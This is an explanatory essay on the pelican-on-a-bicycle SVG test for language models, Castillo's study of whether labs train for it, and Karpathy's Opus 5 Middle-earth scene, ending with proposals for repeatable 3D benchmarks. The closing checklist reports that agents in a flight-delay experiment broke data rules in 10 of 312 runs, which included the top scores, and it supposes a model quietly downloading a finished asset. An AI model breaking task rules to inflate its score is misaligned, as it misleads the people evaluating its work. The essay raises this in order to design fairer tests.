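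A fairer comparison would hold the price constant. GPT-6 Astra still did very well against its predecessors on that basis, since its low-effort pelican cost 9.55 cents and was better than any from GPT-5.6 Sol at any price. Spending more can also produce no picture, as when Willison ran Fable 5.2 at max effort and it used its whole limit of 128,000 tokens on reasoning. The same thing had happened to him with Claude Opus 5.5. But when Playcode repeated its own pelican run with Opus 5.5 at max effort in November, the model finished after 101,695 tokens and drew a road, hills and a bird with both feet on the pedals, for $2.03.

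### Would a laboratory train for pelicans?

People had long told Willison that AI labs must be training for his prompt. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) answered that they would get caught. If a model ever drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and a drop in quality would make the training obvious. He added that any such training was clearly not going well, because even the best pelicans looked "laughably awful". He also quoted a denial by Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, "we do not hill climb on svg art", meaning that the company does not keep adjusting its models to raise their scores on such drawings. He thought that a model trained on the pelicans on his blog would draw some very weird birds.

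The argument from bad results held for about three months, until February 2026, when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drew a pelican on a bicycle with a fish in the basket. Willison later said the model's illustrations were good enough to use. Jeff Dean, who leads the Gemini work at Google, posted a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle doing a skateboard trick and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine. Willison added the video to his post on the model, next to his November warning about testing other creatures on other vehicles.

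The video weakens the argument that cheats would get caught. Willison's check works against a laboratory that practises one picture, but not against one that practises animals on vehicles in general, because the substitute animals will look good too. In October he wrote that Google was the only laboratory he knew of whose staff had invested in SVG specifically. It is debatable whether this counts as cheating, since people do ask models for icons and diagrams and better SVG is a real improvement. But it lets a model do better on the pelican test without improving at anything else, so the ranking could stop reflecting general ability even if no laboratory had trained for the prompt.

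In April, the laptop model Qwen's win over Opus 4.7 gave Willison "a little glint of suspicion". To check, he asked both models for a flamingo riding a unicycle, one of the backup prompts he had kept secret. Opus drew a competent but slightly dull flamingo. Qwen's wore sunglasses and a bow tie and appeared to be smoking, and a comment in the code read "Sunglasses on flamingo!" Willison gave Qwen this round too, partly because of the comment.

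Qwen's flamingo is weak evidence that Alibaba didn't train it only on pelicans, since a model trained that way should have drawn the flamingo badly. Willison had one drawing from each model and preferred the one with more charisma, which is a different quality from a correct frame. Practice on the pelican might also carry over, because a flamingo is another long-legged bird and a unicycle is another machine with pedals. And Willison can't reuse this prompt as a secret test, because publishing the result put the prompt on the internet.

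The models have certainly been trained on text about the test. When Anthropic released its cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, Willison (2026) found in *Claude Haiku 5.5* that the model's reasoning at max effort began "This is the classic pelican-on-bicycle SVG test...". This shows mild contamination, since Haiku's training data evidently included discussion of the prompt and presumably some of the many pelicans people have posted, most of them bad. It does not show that anyone at Anthropic tried to improve the score. Willison responded with another substitute, an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars, which at least differs greatly from the original prompt.

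### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

Checks that try one substitute at a time can catch only crude cheating. For *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) ran a much larger version in July. "Pelicanmaxxing" is slang for tuning a model to do well on the pelican prompt.

Castillo combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, worded almost exactly like Willison's. Seven models drew each prompt three times at the same requested effort, producing 1,008 drawings for about $80. Four models were American (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max). Castillo asked again when a model returned no usable SVG, which happened only 11 times.

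GPT-5.6 Luna then rated each picture from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action. The picture's overall score was the average of the three ratings. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, recorded which way the animal faced and what else was in the scene.

If labs were training for the prompt, pelicans should beat other animals, or bicycles should beat other vehicles, or the pair should do better than the separate results for pelicans and bicycles would suggest. The pelican came sixth of the eight animals, behind the cat, whale, raccoon, heron and antelope. The bicycle came fifth of the six vehicles, almost level with the plane, which did badly partly because several models read "plane" as a flat surface and stood the animal on it. The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of the 48 pairs.

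A low rank proves little by itself, as Castillo points out, because pelicans are harder to draw than cats, and a bicycle needs more parts in the right places than a skateboard. A laboratory might train hard on pelicans and only bring them up to sixth. So Castillo fitted a regression to all 1,008 scores, which in outline is

*score* = *lab* + *pair* + *lab's pelican boost* + *lab's bicycle boost* + *lab's boost for the exact pair* + *noise*.

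The *lab* term accounts for how well a laboratory's model draws in general, and the *pair* term accounts for how hard each of the 48 combinations is for all the models. A pelican boost of 0.2 would mean that a model's pelicans score 0.2 points higher than predicted from its other drawings and the other laboratories' pelicans.

The pelican boosts all fell between −0.11 and +0.14 points, and none was close to statistical significance. The bicycle boosts ran from −0.18 for Grok to +0.27 for Gemini. Gemini's was the only one of the 21 estimates to pass the usual 5% threshold (*p* = 0.022). With 21 independent tests, at least one would pass by luck about 66% of the time, and the standard correction for multiple tests would lower the threshold to about 0.002. For the exact pair, the largest boost was GLM-5.2's +0.35, which is also well within chance (*p* = 0.12). That result is still slightly awkward,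 because Willison had cited GLM-5.2's pelican two days earlier as proof that the test no longer tracked ability.

Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other pair was unanimous. But facing right was common in the rest of the grid too, at about 78% of bicycle pictures and 74% of pelican pictures. People like to photograph bicycles from the right, where the chain is. If the two tendencies simply combine, a pelican on a bicycle should face right about 87% of the time, and 21 in a row would happen by chance about 6% of the time. That is mildly unusual, but something odd could have turned up in any of the 48 pairs. Willison's captions for his Fable 5.1 drawings in September also describe two of the five birds as riding to the left. Suns, scarves and baskets were no stronger evidence of memorisation, since other pairs had recurring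 details too, such as the sun in every picture of a flamingo on a boat.

Willison (2026) called the study excellent and far more diligent than his own spot checks. It makes a large, narrow boost for any one of these models unlikely. Smaller boosts could have gone undetected, because the margins of error average about ±0.6 points on a five-point scale. Castillo did not check whether the judge would give the same picture the same rating twice. A judge biased toward one laboratory's style is less of a problem, since it would raise that laboratory's scores for all 48 pairs and leave the boosts unchanged. For the same reason, the design cannot detect whether a laboratory trained on SVG drawing as a whole, which Castillo considers the more plausible explanation.

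Another limitation, which Castillo doesn't list, is that the regression measures each laboratory's boost relative to the average laboratory. If all seven had trained for the pelican about equally, the *pair* term would absorb the improvement and every boost would come out near zero. The only evidence against that is the raw 42nd place, which is hard to reconcile with a large shared effort but consistent with a small one. The study also used middle-sized models from several companies, such as GPT-5.6 Terra rather than Sol, so its results don't directly apply to the flagships.

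### Good pelicans with bad legs

When Willison posted Fable 5.1's best pelican, the Hacker News commenter swalsh called the pelican "a solved benchmark" and asked for an animated version, which Willison generated for another $1.37. Playcode likewise keeps the pelican only as "the control every model passes". Results from Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, somewhat support this view. It drew a good bicycle frame at every effort level above low, and even at max the drawing cost 3.4 cents. Six months earlier, Opus 4.7 had got the frame wrong twice.

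A close look still reveals faults in the drawings. In Castillo's experiment with mid-2026 models, the judge found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycles. Faults persisted into the autumn. Below max effort, GPT-6 Astra could not reliably put the legs on both sides of the frame. Mistral Large 4 drew both pedals in front of the frame. Meta's Muse Wonder left out one of the bars at max effort, and GLM-5.4's bicycle had an odd joint at the front and did not look as if it would steer. Even the best pelican from Fable 5.2 had strange little fingers on the handlebars and a pouch slightly out of line with the beak.

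The legs are a revealing fault because later shapes in an SVG file cover earlier ones. To draw a rider astride a bicycle, a model has to write the far leg first, then the frame, then the near leg. A model that writes the whole bicycle and then the whole bird will put both legs on the near side, however well it draws each of them. The picture still looks fine at a glance, which is why some people can call the pelican solved while others point to impossible bicycles. Nearly every strong model will satisfy a viewer who only asks for a recognisable pelican on a recognisable bicycle, but many will fail, at least at the cheaper settings, if the viewer wants a bicycle that the bird could ride.

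But a test can stop ranking models reliably long before any of them is perfect, so these faults don't make the pelican test a good way to rank them. Suppose one model gets the legs right in 70% of its drawings and another in 60%. If each draws one pelican, only the better model gets the legs right 28% of the time, only the worse model does 18% of the time, and they tie the other 54%. Having an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold would take about 350 drawings from each model.

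Scoring a few hundred drawings per model, at a fixed price, against a checklist for legs, fork and frame would probably separate the strong models again. Drawing 350 pelicans with Fable 5.1 would cost about $35 at its low setting and over $1,100 at max. But this would rank models by skill at SVG, and judging by GLM-5.2, that ranking would no longer match the one most people want. Playcode made a MacBook its main drawing instead, reasoning that everyone knows what one looks like, so an error of 5% shows.

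## August 2026: what Karpathy asked for and what Claude Opus 5 made

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. It immediately topped Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, which cost twice as much. It was less impressive at drawing a pelican on a bicycle. On Willison's (2026) first attempt, it left the wheels off the bicycle, but his second attempt produced a better drawing.

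Eight days later, on Saturday 1 August, Karpathy wrote on X that we are "starting to leave the territory" in which people test a language model with a pelican on a bicycle. He offered "one idea" for generalising such prompts. He had given Opus 5 the opening of *The Lord of the Rings* and asked it to render the passage in three.js, a JavaScript library that draws 3D graphics in a web browser. He set a budget of a million tokens, which he put at about $10. Opus 5 worked for about two hours and wrote roughly 5,500 lines of code.

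According to The Decoder, the sound came from ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI-generated speech, and not from Opus 5. Karpathy put the source code online, so anyone can play the scene or change it. He summed up his request in one sentence but did not give the full prompt or the effort setting.

Karpathy wrote "three js" as two words in that sentence, and InternetUA's *Незграбно, але цікаво* (2026), a Ukrainian report taken from the news site zn.ua, mistranslated "three" as a number. It said he had asked for three JavaScript versions of the text, when he had asked for one scene.

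### The text he supplied

The scene includes details from the second paragraph of the book, although Karpathy called the text he used the first paragraph and the press repeated this. The first paragraph of chapter one is a single sentence of about 30 words, in which Bilbo Baggins announces a party for his 111th birthday and the village of Hobbiton talks about it. Bilbo's disappearance and a hoard of treasure, which are also in the scene, come from the second paragraph, which is about five times as long. Karpathy therefore probably pasted in at least two paragraphs, or about 185 words, though Opus 5 may instead have known the book well enough to go on without him.

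There is little to draw in those 185 words. Tolkien doesn't say there what Bilbo or his house looks like, and the party has not happened yet. Most of the second paragraph is gossip. The neighbours believe that the hill Bilbo lives in is full of tunnels stuffed with treasure, and they find it unnatural that he looks no older at ninety than he did at fifty. His "remarkable disappearance and unexpected return" refers to the journey in *The Hobbit*, when he left home one morning without telling anyone and came back more than a year later.

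Opus 5 therefore had to invent nearly everything a viewer sees. It also had to choose whether to show the treasure as fact or rumour, and how to show a disappearance from sixty years before the story begins.

### What the scene shows

A three.js program builds a scene from meshes, which are surfaces made of flat polygons. It sets each mesh's shape, colour and 3D position, and adds lights and a camera. The browser redraws the view many times a second, so objects appear to move when their coordinates change between redraws. Karpathy said that Opus 5 had rendered the story procedurally, meaning that code generates the shapes, whereas a game studio would normally load models that an artist had made.

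The result is a short animation with a hobbit house under a dome of turf. Bilbo vanishes and reappears, and the animation ends with a ring. Benzinga's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Has Moved Beyond Simple Prompts* (2026) quotes Karpathy calling it "kind of janky but fun".

Viewers easily found the janky parts. Some windows float detached from the house. Small cubes flutter about, and one viewer who liked them guessed they were bees or butterflies.

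It is easy to leave windows floating in front of a curved house by mistake. Suppose the house is half a sphere with a radius of 10 units. A window 6 units above the ground has to be 8 units from the central axis, because 6² + 8² = 10². If the program puts it 10 units out, where the wall meets the ground, the window floats 2 units in front of the turf. From directly in front, it would still look as if it were in the wall. Opus 5 may have made this mistake, but that is a guess.

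The disappearance is a different kind of mistake. The passage refers to Bilbo's journey, but in the scene he vanishes as if by magic. He does vanish by magic later in the same chapter, when he puts on the ring at his party, and Opus 5 may have confused the two disappearances. The ring at the end of the scene must come from the model's training data, since neither paragraph of the passage mentions one. The house also looks a good deal like the one in Peter Jackson's films. One viewer defended the disappearance as a literal-minded joke that suits a dry, comic text, and thought it seems wrong only to people who know the earlier story. That defence is less convincing because Opus 5 drew on more than the passage.

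Karpathy was mainly impressed that the scene worked at all. The model had to "place and orchestrate various polygon assets" by their coordinates and then write the code that moves them.

### What a million tokens costs

Karpathy's budget was a limit, and the run may have cost less, but some of the coverage reported the budget as the actual cost. The Decoder's summary puts the total at roughly $10, and *Claude Opus 5, Yüzüklerin Efendisi’ni İki Saatte Oyuna Dönüştürdü* (2026), from the Turkish site Donanım Günlüğü, also gives the cost as $10.

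The $10 itself is consistent with Anthropic's prices, given a certain mix of tokens. Anthropic charges less for input tokens than for output tokens. Opus 5 kept the prices of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which Willison noted was twice the price of Opus 4.8, so the rates for Opus 5 were $5 and $25. If a share *x* of a million tokens is output, the cost in dollars is

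*cost* = 5(1 − *x*) + 25*x* = 5 + 20*x*.

This comes to $10 when *x* is 0.25, so the model would have read 750,000 tokens and written 250,000. A million input tokens would cost $5, and a million output tokens would cost $25.

That mix is plausible for a run like this one. At 10 to 15 tokens per line, 5,500 lines of code take 55,000 to 82,500 tokens, which leaves at least 167,500 for reasoning and for code that Opus 5 later replaced. Writing 250,000 tokens in two hours means about 35 per second. Fable 5.1 wrote about 79 per second on Willison's most expensive pelican. At that speed, Opus 5 would have spent under an hour writing and had the rest of the two hours to run the scene and look at it. Anthropic also sells a faster mode of Opus 5 at double the price, but Karpathy can't have had that in mind, because a million tokens of input alone would cost $10.

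All this assumes Anthropic charged the full rate for every token, which is rarely true of long runs. A model keeps no memory between steps, so the agent harness resends the conversation each time, including the code the model has already written. If the conversation grows by 10,000 tokens per step, the model has read over a million tokens in total by the fourteenth step. Companies usually charge much less for input they have just processed.

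Another Opus 5 project from the same week shows the effect of that discount. 新智元's *Opus 5一夜手搓3A级游戏，狂烧6.9亿Token* (2026) reports that one user's 3D game used 690 million tokens and cost $423. That is 61 cents per million, about an eighth of the list price for input, so nearly all of those tokens must have been discounted repeats. If Karpathy had counted his tokens the same way, his million would have cost well under a dollar. He was probably counting only new tokens or converting at a rough average rate.

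His budget is therefore hard to compare with the totals that others published. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt to game AI from rough color blocks* describes a game that used 25 million tokens. If that total includes the repeats, the game could be much less than 25 times as large as Karpathy's scene. A limit in dollars would be clearer, although the same amount would buy more tokens as prices fall. Willison noted that by November the newer Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20 per million tokens, so the same mix of tokens came to $8.

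### What Karpathy claimed

Karpathy wrote only that we are starting to leave one kind of test behind, and he presented the scene as one idea for what might come next. His claim was more modest than the headlines, such as Benzinga's, which has him saying that AI "has moved beyond simple prompts". InternetUA reports that language models are passing to a new stage of development.

Karpathy showed one scene from one model and did not publish a scored comparison of models. His posts therefore don't establish whether a better model would make a better Hobbiton, which a successor to the pelican test would need to show. He also gave no evidence that the pelican test had stopped being useful. Willison had given some evidence of this two weeks earlier, when he wrote that the link between good pelicans and good models was mostly severed. The wheels missing from Opus 5's bicycle fit Willison's argument,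 because the model at the top of a leaderboard failed at the pelican. They fit less well with the idea that models have become too good for the test.

Karpathy also had a stake in the result. The Decoder reports that he has worked at Anthropic since May 2026, on pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from text and other data. He posted the scene a week after his employer released Opus 5, its newest model. He had joined only two months before the release, so he may have had little to do with making the model, but he chose which model to show and which result to post. Readers don't know whether this was his first attempt, or what a model from OpenAI or Google would have made from the same request. He did call the scene janky, though, and spent part of the post on what Opus 5 could not do.

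### Work that nobody would do by hand

Karpathy liked the example partly because no reasonable person would spend the time to write something so specific. He wrote that models have "all the stamina and patience in the world", so such a project now takes people almost no effort.

"Nearly free" is a fair description of one short scene, since few people would write 5,500 lines of code for fun to illustrate two paragraphs. It fits longer texts less well. At $10 for 185 words, the whole novel, at about 480,000 words, would cost around $26,000, which is extremely cheap for an animated film but more than most people would spend on a whim.

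He then imagined worlds made on demand, in which a user could enter a story as the hero or a minor character. He compared this to an "ephemeral GTA", after *Grand Theft Auto*, a series of games in which players roam a large city. This part of his post seems to be the source of Donanım Günlüğü's headline that Opus 5 turned *The Lord of the Rings* into a game in two hours. Opus 5 made an animation to watch, and Karpathy suggested the game as a future possibility.

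### Checking a moving scene with still pictures

His last point was that language models "can't easily audit their work" in worlds and games because they have no efficient, built-in way to watch a video or play a game. Opus 5 had to check its scene by taking a large number of screenshots, a process 新智元 compared to the parable of the blind men who each feel one part of an elephant. Opus 5 made several mistakes, and quite a few rough edges remained in the finished version. Karpathy thinks models still lack the basic abilities of multimodality (here, taking in video as well as text) and game playing.

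Screenshots are a poor way to check an animation because faults can come and go between them. If a character's arm passes through a wall for half a second, and the model takes a screenshot for every five seconds of the animation, it has a one in ten chance of catching the fault. That chance also depends on the camera position. Donanım Günlüğü says Opus 5 had to take its screenshots one by one from different points, and attributes the remaining faults to this slow process.

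More screenshots would help, but they use up the budget. If each one takes 1,500 tokens, viewing a one-minute animation once at one screenshot per second would take 90,000 tokens, or 9% of Karpathy's budget. Viewing all 1,800 frames, at 30 frames per second, would take 2.7 million tokens, nearly three times the budget. The model would also have to look again after every round of repairs.

Models can sometimes use code to make up for what they can't see. In a test that Anthropic described when it released Opus 5, the model had to write code that rebuilt a machine part in 3D from a drawing it had no way to view. Opus 5 wrote software to extract the lines from the raw pixels, then reconstructed the whole part. It could have checked some of the hobbit house in a similar way, since a few lines of code can calculate whether each window touches the wall. But the same method would not have shown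 that Bilbo's disappearance was wrong, because the code for that may have done exactly what Opus 5 intended.

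## What changes between one drawing and a 3D world built on a budget

Karpathy's test differs from the unicorn and pelican tests in most ways, but the model still writes its picture as code, and people still judge the result by eye.

| | Pelican test | Middle-earth test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One line naming a subject | About 185 words of a novel, with a request to render them |
| Output | An SVG file showing one flat picture | About 5,500 lines of three.js showing an animated 3D scene |
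| What the model has to place | Shapes in two dimensions, in the right drawing order | Objects, lights and a camera in three dimensions, at every moment of the animation |
| Chances to look and repair | None | Many, through screenshots |
| Limit on spending | None beyond the model's own output limit | One million tokens, or roughly $10 |
| Time | Seconds to minutes | About two hours |
| Full prompt | Published | Not published |
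| Models tried | Dozens since October 2024 | One |
| Judging | By eye, with no fixed scoring rule | By eye, with no fixed scoring rule |

Anyone who has installed Willison's tool and entered an API key can run the pelican test with a single command, but Karpathy's run is harder for others to repeat.

### A passage in place of a subject

A viewer can check a drawing against the pelican prompt by looking for a pelican, a bicycle and some riding. A passage from a novel doesn't list what to show, so the model has to decide that first. One model might build the neighbours gossiping and another the tunnels full of treasure. A judge would then be comparing the models' choices of what to show as well as their skill.

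This freedom lets the task test how well a model reads, which the pelican test barely does. Opus 5 misread Bilbo's disappearance, and a model that drew better could still have made the same mistake. But people can easily disagree about whether something like this is a mistake, and one viewer took the disappearance for a joke.

A more detailed prompt makes scoring easier. For *WorldBench*, Bakshi (2026) asked five models for a floating island in three.js, using a prompt of about 2,000 words. The prompt names ten regions and specifies their relative positions, with the forest in front of the mountains and the volcano away from the desert, but leaves the coordinates to the model. Bakshi could then check each island for 73 required items, such as cacti in the desert. However, this much detail leaves the model much less to interpret.

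Working from words may also be easier than copying something exactly, because a scene from a novel has no original to show that a hill, for example, is two metres too low. *Frontier3DBench* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 145 building tasks, and all 11 scored higher when building from a written description than when reproducing a picture. The overall leader, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 82.1 out of 100 for objects described in words and 66.3 for objects shown in a single image. The two kinds of task have different scoring rules, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide.

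### Depth and motion

In a flat drawing, two numbers fix where a shape appears. In a 3D scene, what the viewer sees also depends on the camera's position and direction. Suppose the camera is at (−2, 3, 5) and looks along (2, 1, −1). An oak stands at (4, 5, −8) and a gate at (6, 4, 3). Which is nearer to the camera, and does the camera see both?

Subtracting the camera's position gives the oak's position relative to the camera, (6, 2, −13), and the gate's, (8, 1, −2). An object's depth is how far away it is along the line of sight. To find it, multiply the relative position by the viewing direction, coordinate by coordinate, add up the results, and divide by the length of the direction vector, which is √6:

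*oak's depth* = (6×2 + 2×1 + 13×1) / √6 = 27 / √6 ≈ 11.0

*gate's depth* = (8×2 + 1×1 + 2×1) / √6 = 19 / √6 ≈ 7.8

The gate is nearer, at a straight-line distance of √69 ≈ 8.3, compared with √209 ≈ 14.5 for the oak. Depth divided by distance is the cosine of the angle between the object and the line of sight. That angle is about 40 degrees for the oak and 21 for the gate. A camera with a 60-degree view sees 30 degrees to each side of its line of sight, so it shows the gate and misses the oak.

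What the camera shows also depends on the shape of the window. In three.js, the field of view is the vertical angle. On a widescreen monitor, a vertical angle of 60 degrees gives a horizontal angle of about 91 degrees, and the oak appears near the left edge.

Camera motion can also break an arrangement that worked a moment earlier. If the camera moves four units forward, the gate's depth falls to about 3.8 while its distance from the line of sight stays at about 3.0. The gate is then 38 degrees off the line of sight, outside the 60-degree view, which extends only 30 degrees to each side.

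A scene needs many such decisions. If a model gets each placement right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, a drawing with 30 parts has a 74% chance of being free of errors, and a scene with 200 parts has a 13% chance. The odds are better for a well-built scene, because a careful programmer attaches the windows to the house so they move together. Still, the larger number of placements helps explain why a model that can draw a decent bird leaves windows hanging in the air.

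*Frontier3DBench* suggests that movement is a particular weakness. In its 15 largest tasks, models built worlds that a player could walk around and use. Single mechanisms mostly worked, with an average score of 83 out of 100. The score was only 21 for whether moving parts had room to move, and 30 for activities that required several steps in the right order.

A world is also harder to judge by eye than a picture, since a viewer sees only what the camera passes. Bakshi checked each required item twice, once in the code and once in pictures of the running world. The two checks disagreed on 115 of 365 items, or 32%. For 105 of those, the code was there but no picture showed the item. Some of these items never appeared in the world, and others were somewhere the camera had not gone. Two people exploring the same hobbit village could disagree because they walked in different directions.

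Still pictures can mislead a judge about motion too. The AI model that judged Bakshi's pictures reported falling rain in two worlds. When Bakshi held the camera still and compared frames two seconds apart, 38.4% of the pixels had changed in one world and none in the other.

### Looking at the work and trying again

A model taking the pelican test has to get everything right in one answer. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which tests how well models write scripts for the 3D program Blender, has a setting, *T*, for the number of attempts. The model writes its script once if *T* = 1, but with a higher *T* it can revise the script after seeing error messages or pictures of the result, and only the final version counts.

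A script that crashes produces an error message, but a floating window usually doesn't, although a picture can reveal it. Bakshi allowed up to five rounds of repairs and sent back only error messages, so no model received a picture of its island. Opus 5 did receive screenshots of its scene. The Middle-earth test therefore also rewards a model for finding its own mistakes. Glaser's pelican experiment suggested that this is a separate skill from drawing well the first time.

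A mediocre model that patiently inspects and repairs its work could beat a better one that stops early. Viewers who see only the finished scene can't tell which kind of model made it. If Karpathy had also published the first version that ran, they could have seen how much of the result came from repairs.

### What a budget controls

The pelican test has no spending limit, and the cost of a drawing from the same model can vary more than thirtyfold depending on the effort setting. If every model has the same limit, none can win by spending ten times as much as the others.

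A tester who repeats the task at several spending limits can also plot quality against cost. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 160 accounting tasks with limits of $1, $5, $10 or $50 per task, and the winner changed with the budget. At $1, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% of the grading criteria and Claude Fable 5 only 11.8%, largely because a dollar buys few of Fable's tokens. At $50, Fable led with 55.2%, against about 52% for Muse Spark. But Fable spent an average of $32.36 per run at that limit and Muse Spark $5.25, so many buyers would still prefer Muse Spark.

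A tester has to set token limits deliberately to learn how they affect scores. When Benchek and colleagues compared tasks within a single budget, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, because those tasks tended to be harder. Someone who only compared low-token runs with high-token ones might conclude that using more tokens makes models worse.

Karpathy gave his budget in tokens and added a rough dollar figure. To compare several models, he would have to choose one unit. Equal token budgets can cost very different amounts. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), one system cost about 3.7 times as much as another with the same token budget. A token is also not a fixed amount of text, because companies use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens.

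The same dollar budget buys different amounts of work from different models. If 10% of tokens are output, as Benchek and colleagues assumed, $10 buys about 1.43 million tokens from Opus 5, 0.71 million from Fable 5 and, at the prices Willison lists, 0.89 million from Fable 5.2. Giving more expensive models fewer tokens is reasonable for testing what a customer gets for $10, but less reasonable for testing which model understands space best.

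It makes sense to record both dollars and tokens, because the comparison between models depends on which one is used. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), in which models play board games against each other, plots strength against dollars and against tokens. Each plot marks the models that no other model beats on both strength and economy, and the marked models differ between the two plots.

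Discounts for repeated input also complicate the dollar figure. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) estimated that the same job on the same model would cost $0.08 through one harness and $1.86 through another. Most of the difference came from how much of the input qualified for the discount.

A budget also sets only a maximum, so models with the same limit can spend different amounts. Under a $10 limit, one model might finish its scene after $3 while another uses all $10. In the accounting test, models used on average only 64.7% of the tokens that $50 allowed. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a test of programming agents, reports that using more tokens improves results at first, but that results then level off or decline because many long runs repeat the same steps without making progress.

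Telling the model how much budget remains seems to help slightly. Benchek and colleagues tested three models with no limit and with a visible limit of five million tokens, and all three did a little better with the limit. They think a visible limit encourages a model to settle on an answer. Their harness also gives a model that runs out of tokens one last turn to submit its work, which avoids results like Fable 5.2's pelican attempt, which used up its tokens and produced no picture.

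### Model and harness

The Middle-earth scene came from a model running in a harness, whereas Willison's pelicans come from a model with almost no harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) points out that the harness controls what the model sees and when the run ends. In Karpathy's run, the harness would have affected how Opus 5 could take screenshots and how much of its earlier work it could still read. A better screenshot tool might have fixed the floating windows without any change to the model.

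The harness can have a large effect on a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found differences of up to 28 percentage points for one model on questions that require tools.

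The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found on SWE-bench Verified that the advantage of a complex harness over a simple one generally shrinks as models improve. Starace predicted the same for GAIA but found that the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured harnesses on the harder questions.

In the accounting test, changing the harness moved scores by only 1.2 points on average. Benchek and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistakes the best models made. They usually found the right documents but reasoned badly about them, and a harness can't do much to fix bad reasoning. I expect the harness to matter more for 3D scenes, because the model can see what it has built only through the harness.

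To separate the two, a tester can run every model in every harness, several times each, and treat a score as a sum:

*score* = *average* + *model* + *harness* + *fit* + *luck*.

The *model* term is how much better a model does than others across all the harnesses, and the *harness* term is how much better a harness does than others across all the models. *Fit* is how much better or worse a combination does than those two terms predict. Repeated runs of the same combination give an estimate of *luck*. *MedicalHarness* divides the variation in its scores this way, swapping harnesses while keeping the tasks, model version and time limit fixed.

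The *fit* term can be large enough to change a ranking. In the accounting test, Grok 4.5 scored 7.5 points higher with the more elaborate harness and overtook GLM-5.2, while most other models' scores barely changed. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that the best harness for one model isn't always the best for another.

Using the same harness for everyone may therefore favor some models. Lin and colleagues instead ran most models in their makers' own harnesses, which is closer to what customers use. But then a model's score also reflects the quality of its maker's harness. Three of the models they tested came from companies without their own harness and had to run in Claude Code, a competitor's product.

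The harness also affects how much a model can build within a budget. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites earlier work in which some harnesses used up to forty times as many tokens per solved task as others, though the share of tasks solved changed little. With a budget of a million tokens, a wasteful harness could leave the model few tokens for the scene.

### What one run is worth

Suppose model A makes the better scene in 60% of paired runs, where each model does the task once and a judge compares the results. A ranking based on one pair is wrong 40% of the time. If the tester runs 11 pairs and goes with the majority, the ranking is still wrong about 25% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 5% takes around 65 pairs.

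Comparing 11 pairs of pelicans costs about $2 at 10 cents per drawing, and comparing 65 pairs costs $13. The same comparisons cost $220 and $1,300 for scenes at $10 each. The 22 scenes in 11 pairs also take 44 hours of running time at two hours per run, although the runs can overlap.

Unreliable judging makes this worse. If the judge picks the better scene only 80% of the time, A's share of wins falls from 60% to 56%, and the majority of 11 pairs is wrong about 34% of the time. Some unreliability is likely. When Bakshi altered parts of one island and had the AI judge grade it again, the judge changed its verdict on 7 of the 32 unaltered items.

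Real agents vary about this much. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of model and harness 52 times. The typical spread between runs of the same combination was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker combination came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. A larger model from the same family was clearly better on average, but it still lost 28% of single-run comparisons.

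Averaging helps quickly at first. If *r* is the share of the variation in single-run scores that reflects real differences between models, the share for an average of *k* runs is

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

*Business Arena* (2026), in which models run simulated companies, reports 0.893 for five runs and 0.944 for ten, which implies about 0.63 for one. The models it tested differed widely in ability. For models of similar ability, *r* would be lower and the tester would need more runs.

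Luck affects the overall score less in tests with many tasks, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), overall success rates varied by only about one percentage point between repeated runs, and no model changed rank. The Middle-earth test has a single task, so its result depends more on luck.

People who post demonstrations may also run a task several times and show the best result. This is a sensible way to get a good scene, and in the flight-delay experiment, keeping the best of three attempts reliably improved the final program. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that picking the best run after seeing the results is misleading in a comparison. A model with a few brilliant scenes and many failures would look better than one that is consistently good.

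### A version that others could repeat

To turn Karpathy's idea into a benchmark, a tester would need to settle at least the following.

1. Every model gets exactly the same text and prompt, and the tester publishes both. The prompt should say whether the model may download ready-made 3D objects, and someone should check the code afterwards. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules about data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A model that quietly downloaded a finished hobbit house could win in the same way.
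2. The main comparison uses one published harness, with the same screenshot tool for everyone. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes this arrangement for office work, with an openly available harness and a limit of 500 turns per task. A second set of runs in the makers' own harnesses would show how much the choice matters.
3. The budget is in dollars at list prices, and the model can see how much is left. The tester also records the tokens used and the actual cost, since some models will stop early.
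4. Each model does the task at least ten times, and the tester publishes every result, including the failures.
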